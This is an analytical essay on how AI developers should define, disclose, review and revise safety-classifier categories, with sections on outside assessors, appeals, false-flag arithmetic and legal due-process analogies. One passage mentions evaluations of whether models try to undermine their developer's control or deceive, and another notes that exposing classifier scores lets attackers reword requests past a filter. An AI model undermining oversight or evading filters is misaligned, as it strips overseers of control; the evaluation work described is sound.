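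In a similar trial in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to contested requests, compared their views with its published rules for model behaviour, and then revised some of the rules. In both trials, the company decided which suggestions to adopt. Participants considered how a model should behave in general and did not write the definitions that biology or cybersecurity classifiers enforce.

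These trials assume that people should have a say in rules that affect them. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, bases this on human rights law and the UN's guiding principles for business, which call on companies to consult the people their products affect. Where that is impractical, companies can consult independent experts or civil society groups instead. Wisniak adds that most of the people who currently judge which answers are unsafe are technical AI experts from well-off backgrounds. A rule that seems obvious to them may seem strange to someone in another country or profession.

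The main objection to having a cross-section of the public define the categories is that most people know little about pathogens and can't safely be shown the details on which some lines depend. A sample of 1,000 Americans would probably include no virologist. For a specialised category, it would make more sense to consult the people the filter blocks and the people who would be exposed if it failed. The wider public could answer a broader question, such as how many innocent requests a company may block to stop one dangerous one.

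### The deploying organisation

A school, a hospital and a company that tests computer security need different filters. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that let each organisation write its own policy. The organisation supplies the policy along with the text it wants checked. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and returns a decision with an explanation. An organisation that finds a rule too broad can rewrite it without retraining the model.

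OpenAI developed the models with ROOST, a non-profit group that builds open safety tools, and several companies, including the chat platform Discord, tried the models early. With these models, a small organisation can now define a category without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on many such examples may still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every text takes more time and computing power.

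The best argument for this approach is that the organisation knows its users. A security firm, for instance, knows which systems its testers have permission to attack.

But the organisation can also write a bad policy. An employer could block questions about trade unions, and a careless company could permit help with weapons. The people using the service would still be subject to a policy written by someone they did not choose. The tool also adds a filter without removing the developer's. A hospital that used it with Fable 5 would still have run into Anthropic's biology filter, and could have avoided it only by switching models.

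### Different authors for different categories

No single author suits every category, because the harm, the knowledge needed and the risk of abuse all vary.

A government seems the right body to set the outer limits for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Governments have done this for materials, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts dangerous chemicals into three published schedules. Dangerous questions are harder to list than dangerous chemicals, so specialists would have to turn the limits into rules for a classifier, and they should include working biologists. The developer would still have to choose a safety margin, since it knows how its classifier fails. It should label that margin as its own choice so that users do not mistake the company's caution for the law.

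Legislatures have already defined most crimes, but the law does not settle how much help a model may give with a task that is legal for some people and criminal for others, such as breaking into a network. Developers probably have to write that rule, with advice from security professionals, and let organisations that deploy the model vouch for what their own staff may do.

Governments should have less influence over how a filter defines extremism, because they sometimes apply the label to opponents. A definition based on violent conduct is safer. People from the regions concerned should help write it, since they are more likely to know how words such as "shaheed" are used.

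People disagree about some lawful content, such as sexual fiction for adults or one-sided political arguments, mainly because their values differ. Misclassifying it rarely causes a catastrophe. Deploying organisations and adult users can make most choices about this content themselves, and public input could help the developer set the default. A government that defined this category would be restricting legal speech.

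Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI development does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The company has a commercial interest in the restriction, so a developer should have less freedom to define this category alone than to define any other.

Some requests would fall into more than one category. A question about a banned group's explosives concerns both extremism and weapons, and a historian might be entitled to an answer under the extremism definition but not under the weapons definition. The developer would need a rule for such overlaps. Here the limits on weapons should probably prevail, because a historian rarely needs working instructions.

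### What outside assessors may examine

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organizations examine their work from within the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reported that the company let in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

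Much of this work is about whether the models themselves can be trusted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Neither group was asked to decide whether a filter's categories are too broad.

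OpenAI says that the assessments also cover safeguards, which could include filters. But people who test a filter usually look for dangerous requests that get through, so they accept the category's definition as given. To judge the definition, they would need the written rules, a sample of blocked requests and colleagues who know the field. SecureBio has the biological knowledge, but a biosecurity group may be quicker to notice a gap in the filter than to notice that a virologist has been blocked.

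Assessors may also be unable to publish everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could similarly withhold a classifier's rules on the grounds that they could help attackers. METR might then be able to report that a biology category was too broad, but not quote the sentence that made it so.

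OpenAI's pilot looks narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with his earlier offer of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If an assessor with that right asked for the category rules and did not get them, it could at least tell users that.

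## What notice, appeal and revision AI developers owe

A government that blacklists a company usually owes it reasons and a chance to reply. AI developers can raise objections that have some force, but these mostly affect how much process a developer owes and when, not whether it owes any. Developers can object that they are not governments, that explanations help people get around the filters, and that nobody could hear complaints about millions of decisions a day.

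### Duties of a private company

In the United States, the Constitution binds a private body only if the law treats its conduct as the government's. The Supreme Court read this "state action" rule narrowly in 2019. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez had made a film criticising the non-profit that ran some of New York City's public-access television channels. The non-profit broadcast the film and later suspended them, citing the film's threats to staff and an earlier physical altercation. They sued the non-profit, arguing that it was punishing them for their views.

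According to the Harvard Law Review's case comment *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private body can become a state actor if the government compels its act, becomes entwined with it in carrying out its functions, or delegates a public function to it. Halleck and Melendez relied on the third condition and lost, because the function must be one that only governments have traditionally performed, such as running elections. They lost even though the city had chosen the operator and the rules required it to air whatever the public submitted. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a city should not escape the First Amendment by handing a public forum to a private agent (Hudson, *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*).

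The Ninth Circuit applied the rule to the internet in 2020. YouTube had hidden several dozen videos by Prager University, a conservative media group, from viewers who used its filtered "Restricted Mode". The court held that YouTube is a private forum however many people use it, according to Justia's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). Prager also argued that YouTube had bound itself to the First Amendment by claiming to be a neutral public forum. The court rejected this "novel opt-in theory of the First Amendment", as quoted in Eric Goldman's *YouTube Isn’t a State Actor (DUH)*. By the same reasoning, an AI developer does not take on constitutional duties by praising openness in a blog post.

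A biologist whom Fable 5 blocks therefore has no constitutional claim against Anthropic. A programmer might have a slightly stronger case, because Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier with the government in June 2026, while export controls kept its models offline. If that classifier blocked a harmless request, the programmer could argue that officials compelled the block. The Harvard comment calls this kind of government pressure "collateral censorship" and warns that a broad reading of *Halleck* would exempt it from constitutional limits.

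When a judge orders a ban, the state has clearly acted, but that does not guarantee that anyone speaks for the person who loses access. In 2026 a woman identified as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep a former partner off ChatGPT, and the judge ordered that his account stay blocked. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who followed the hearing and heard "no meaningful discussion" of the user's speech rights.

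Contracts can create duties where the Constitution does not, but developers write the terms and can reserve wide discretion. Vague promises give users little protection. In Prager's case, the court treated YouTube's statements about free expression as opinion and its description of Restricted Mode as an explanation of a tool, so neither counted as false advertising. A specific promise, such as answering every appeal within 14 days, would be easier to enforce as a contract.

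A statute could go further, as the EU's complaint rules do for some services. In the United States, it would probably face a free-speech challenge, since EFF argues that platforms have their own First Amendment right to manage what they carry. Platforms made that argument against state moderation laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). According to *First Amendment Governance*, the Supreme Court decided that case on the requirements for challenging a whole law at once. A law requiring developers to identify the rule they applied would interfere less than one dictating the rule, but it is uncertain whether American courts would uphold it.

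The moral case for these duties, which holds even without a statute, is that a developer restricts some people to protect others, those people can lose work as a result, and only the developer knows the reason. Competition gives users some protection, as when Joshua Quick got a good answer from another model for five cents. The duty should therefore grow with the harm and with the difficulty of finding a substitute, so that it is much stronger for a ban from the only model that can do someone's job than for a single refusal, where it is weak.

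### What an explanation reveals to an attacker

Some kinds of information in a notice help an attacker more than others. Anyone can already find out that a filter has acted, and usually which subject triggered it, by testing requests. Disclosing the written rule helps an attacker somewhat more. The classifier's score is the most dangerous to reveal, because an attacker who sees it can keep rewording a request until the score drops below the threshold. The claim that notice helps evaders therefore supports withholding scores, but hardly supports withholding the name of the category.

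In Hesai's case, Judge Garcia would not accept a general claim of this kind from the Pentagon and asked for a reason specific to the company. A developer could adopt the same rule by having staff write down, before withholding something, what it is, how an attacker would use it and why a less detailed version would not do. An outside reviewer could check these notes later.

If an AI developer is watching 20 accounts that have divided a weapons project among them, it has a good reason to close them all before notifying any of the owners, because telling one would warn the other 19. But OpenAI had already revealed its suspicion when it sent a "Cyber Abuse" warning to the user who had built an export tool, so it needed a separate reason for not identifying the conversation that prompted the warning.

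In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron (2008) wants government agencies to publish the source code of software that decides people's rights, but concedes that systems such as the No Fly List may need an exception. She also suggests that it may be worth keeping the details of software tests confidential, so that contractors cannot build a system that merely passes them. For the same reason, an AI developer could publish its rules and keep its test prompts private.

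Classifiers also limit what a developer can explain. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, says of government decisions that "a black box system offers no notice" (Duke Law School, 2026). He favours "interpretable" systems, which show the factors and weights behind each prediction. Most safety classifiers cannot do this, but a second model could check the request against the written rule and draft a reason. That seems good enough for a refusal, because the user mainly needs to know which rule to argue about. When the developer bans someone, a person should write the reasons.

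### An example with 50,000 false flags a day

As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 50,095 ≈ 0.2%

As with the invented test for attackers among air travellers, false flags far outnumber correct ones, here by more than 500 to one.

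If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the developer would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If users appealed 3.5% of the flags, the rate at which banned Anthropic users appealed in early 2026, about 37 people could handle the appeals, but some 48,000 false flags a day would not be appealed. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would prevent 45,000 false flags a day without anyone appealing. Even then, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

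The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that more individual appeals on social media produce "accountability theatre", because companies make the important decisions earlier, when they design the system. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek gives the example of Facebook's ban on advertisements for masks early in the pandemic, which also caught volunteers who were making them. Facebook could not get every case right, so it had to choose which mistakes it preferred. Douek proposes that companies publish annual plans, submit to audits and separate the people who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying.

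Douek also points out that the people who appeal are unrepresentative. Facebook's Oversight Board received about 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Facebook probably did not make 20 times as many mistakes in removing posts as in leaving them up. The problem is more extreme for AI filters, because nobody appeals when a model gives them help it should have refused. The five attacks that the filter missed in the example would never reach an appeals team.

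#### Rules that change inside the software

Citron worries that programmers can change a rule without anyone noticing, including themselves. From 2004 to 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that Colorado used to decide who received public benefits. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. The state took about two years to fix it, although a newspaper had reported the problem.

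Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The software classifies her as not homeless and gives her fewer food stamps. A caseworker may have recorded the stay wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives. She needs a hearing in the first case, and the public should have had a chance to comment on the rule in the second, but she cannot tell which happened. Quick also could not tell whether his biology question was refused because of an error in his case or because of the rule itself.

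Unlike Douek, Citron would strengthen individual hearings. She argues that courts applying the *Mathews* test usually assume an extra safeguard costs money in every future case. Hiring an expert to find a faulty rule in software is expensive, but it happens once, and the correction helps everyone the rule would have affected. Judges who count only the benefit to one claimant will therefore undervalue the hearing.

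This reasoning applies less well to classifiers. A programmer in Colorado could correct one rule, but retraining a classifier to allow one kind of request can change how it treats others, so the developer has to test it again after each retraining. Citron recommends that independent experts write varied test cases with known correct answers, and that agencies run them before launch, during use and whenever a policy changes.

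Citron's and Douek's views can be reconciled. Appeals are a poor way to correct 50,000 mistakes one at a time, but a good way to discover that hundreds of them have the same cause, if someone is responsible for looking for it. Klonick (2023) makes a related objection to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, arguing that individual decisions are part of the system and that nobody can understand the system without them. Appeals also bring in facts that an audit of prompts would miss, such as a client's permission for a security test.

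#### Why a flag is weak evidence

A second check can increase the share of flags that are correct. If it kept 95% of the correct flags in the example and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 500 false flags would remain, so about 15% would be correct. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) propose building disagreement into automated moderation through "contesting algorithms" and a separation of functions. An AI developer could have one team build the filter and another build a model that generates arguments for allowing each flagged request.

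Even after that second check, about five in six flagged requests would be harmless. A flag can justify withholding an answer, but banning the user or calling the police requires more evidence.

Human reviewers make mistakes both by upholding false flags and by overturning correct ones. Citron describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when it shows signs of malfunctioning. Reviewers who see hundreds of false flags for every correct one may instead get used to dismissing them. Jane Doe's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's filter flagged her former partner's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the complaint says that a safety team member reviewed the account the next day and called the suspension a mistake, although the chats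 named people he was targeting. Police arrested the former partner in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

If the allegation is true, a human reviewer restored a dangerous person's access after a quick review. Requiring reviewers to record the evidence for their decision and how far they relied on the flag would help counter both habits. Citron cites research in which people who had to explain their reliance on a computer were less biased towards it.

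### Matching the procedure to the measure

The *Mathews* factors are the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of reducing that risk. They lead to different results for the five measures a developer can take.

A refusal usually does the user little harm, since they can rephrase the question or try another model, and there are far too many refusals for staff to review each one. But an immediate notice takes almost no effort to provide, and it prevents the user from wasting time guessing.

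A fallback to a weaker model does even less harm if that model can do the task and the user knows about the switch, so the notice should name the model that replied.

Account flags are more serious because mistakes accumulate. With the 0.5% error rate in the example, someone who sent 100 harmless requests a day would get three false flags in about six days. A developer that restricted accounts after three flags would soon restrict many of its most active customers. It should have a person review the conversations before restricting an account, and flags should expire after a while.

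A ban can stop someone's work and cut off access to their records, so the developer should normally hear from the user before imposing one. If it had specific evidence of danger or of fake accounts created in bulk, it could suspend the account immediately and review the case promptly afterward. The reviewer should not belong to the team that detected the violation.

Reporting a user to the police can lead to a search or an arrest, which the developer cannot undo by admitting a mistake. Warning the user first might let a dangerous person destroy evidence or act sooner. The checks therefore have to happen before the report and without the user's knowledge, much as a judge examines a request for a warrant before a search. If someone's life seems to be in immediate danger, these checks have to be short.

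The table applies this reasoning to what developers should do. It is an argument, not settled law, and the exact periods are judgements. Where a law such as the EU's Digital Services Act requires more, the law prevails.

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Immediately, on screen | The category, with a link to its rule | A second model on request; staff check samples | Seconds for the recheck; monthly for samples |
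| Fallback | Immediately, naming the model that answered | The category, with a link to its rule | A second model on request; staff check samples | Seconds for the recheck; monthly for samples |
| Account flag | Before it restricts the account | The rule and the conversations concerned | A trained employee | Five working days; the flag lapses after 90 days |
| Ban | Beforehand, unless there is a specific danger | The facts, the rule and any use of automation, in writing | An employee from another team, then an outside reviewer | Seven days inside the company; 30 days outside |
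| Report to police | Afterwards, once it is safe and lawful | A written finding before the report; a summary for the user later | Two trained employees beforehand; an outside auditor afterwards | Hours, or less in an emergency; delayed notice reconsidered every 90 days |

Bans would probably cost the most to handle. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took half an hour to review, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers, though staff could deal with obviously fake accounts much faster. Finance departments would object, especially to spending this money on free users. Some companies might respond by offering fewer free accounts, which would hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

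Security teams would object to telling users which conversations led to an account flag. They could withhold that information in a particular case if they gave a specific reason. Users may also dislike human review, because it requires staff to read private conversations. After a refusal or a fallback, the user should be able to choose whether a person reviews the conversation.

### Changing the category itself

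An appeal against a single decision cannot help a virologist whose field the category deliberately covers. Changing the category's definition needs a separate procedure, which should cover the safety margin and the threshold as well as the wording.

#### Published definitions

A developer should publish what each category restricts, what it permits and roughly how wide a safety margin it adds, because people cannot object to a category they don't know exists. Jane Doe's lawsuit describes the "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier as previously undisclosed, according to Hoodline (2026).

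Attackers can use a published list of permitted research to disguise their requests, so biosecurity teams would object to publishing one. The developer could address much of their concern by describing the permitted kinds of work and keeping the most revealing examples private. It should not have to publish the classifier itself, since attackers could then test disguises on their own computers without being noticed.

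#### A change log

The log would record every change in what the filter blocks, with the date and the reason, even when the written rule stayed the same. Citron could document Colorado's wrong rules because the state kept notes on its corrections, some of which she obtained through a public-records request. Users can't file such a request with a private company, so the log would have to be public from the start.

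Keeping a log takes little staff time, but attackers can learn from it when a filter has become looser. Company lawyers would also dislike it, because each correction is a dated admission that the earlier version was wrong.

#### Comment before changes that are not urgent

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. A developer could give people 30 days to comment before it restricts a new kind of work. Bug fixes and urgent changes would not need a comment period, but the developer should invite comments on urgent changes after making them.

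Product teams would object to the delay, since they may release several models a year. The history of American agencies gives them some support, because the cost and slowness of rulemaking led officials to make policy in other ways. Blocked users could also object to waiting for a rule that helped them. A narrower rule could therefore take effect sooner, after specialists had checked it for dangerous gaps. Biosecurity groups might still want the full 30 days, because a company can't take back weapons instructions the way it can reverse a refusal.

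#### Expiry dates for emergency breadth

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because a better one was not ready. A developer that does this should set a date, perhaps 90 days ahead, when the extra breadth ends unless a named executive renews it and publishes the reasons. Douek says Facebook has used temporary "break-glass" measures at tense moments such as elections, and has defended relaxing them afterwards by saying that they catch more legitimate speech.

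The deadline may arrive before a better classifier is ready. Safety teams would object to any deadline that could force them to leave a gap in protection, so the rule has to allow renewal. Renewals can become routine, as they have for some sanctions listings, so each one should require new evidence about the remaining risk and the number of harmless requests blocked.

#### Published error rates

Developers should publish figures on false positives and missed attacks for each category, with separate figures for the professions most affected. Developers often do not know what their users do for a living, but they could test a filter on routine tasks written by working biologists, as LatchBio did.

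Missed attacks are harder to measure. In the invented example, the filter misses five malicious requests among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. Developers would need testers to send disguised attacks and count how many got through. The result would depend on the testers' skill. The report should describe the tests without reproducing the attacks.

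Marketing departments would object to figures that make a rival's filter look better. Privacy groups might object to staff reading samples of real conversations. Companies might also improve the published number and little else. Klonick cites research in which closer observation led factory workers to hide what they were doing, and Ari Waldman, reviewing Douek's article in Jotwell, warns that compliance with system-wide rules can also be just for show. Outside auditors should therefore choose some of the tests without telling the developer in advance.

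#### Standing for affected groups

A society of virologists should have standing (the right to bring a complaint) to challenge a definition on behalf of its members, using dozens of blocked requests as evidence. Douek proposes "aggregated claims" like this. The developer would have to answer the group in writing and explain why a narrower rule would not work.

People whom a loose filter could endanger need the same right. Jane Doe says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and that the company failed to act. A system open only to account holders would not have accepted her complaint.

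Preparing and answering such challenges takes expert time, and well-organised professions would have an advantage over patients or independent researchers. Companies would object that competitors and campaigners could flood them with complaints, but a company could limit each group to one challenge per category a year unless the group had new evidence. Citron suggests Denver's Welfare Reform Board as a model for balancing interests. Its members included welfare recipients, business representatives and service providers.

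#### An independent reviewer

The reviewer would hear challenges to a category's definition and final appeals against bans. It should be able to read the private rules and conclude that a category is too broad, even if the filter applied it correctly. Under a default modelled on the UN Ombudsperson's process, the reviewer's recommendation could take effect after 60 days unless the developer's board rejected it and published its reasons.

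An outside reviewer would need secure offices, technical staff and funding that the company could not withdraw after an unwelcome decision. Several developers could share the cost. Executives would object to letting an outsider weaken a safeguard when the public would still blame the company if it failed. Security officials would worry that dangerous details could leak from one more place.

A government agency could be the reviewer for weapons categories, but Klonick gives a good reason not to let one review lawful speech. She warns against letting an agency enforce an undefined standard such as "quality" on what citizens say. For categories that include political or religious material, the reviewer should be independent of both the company and the government and publish its decisions in enough detail for users to compare them.
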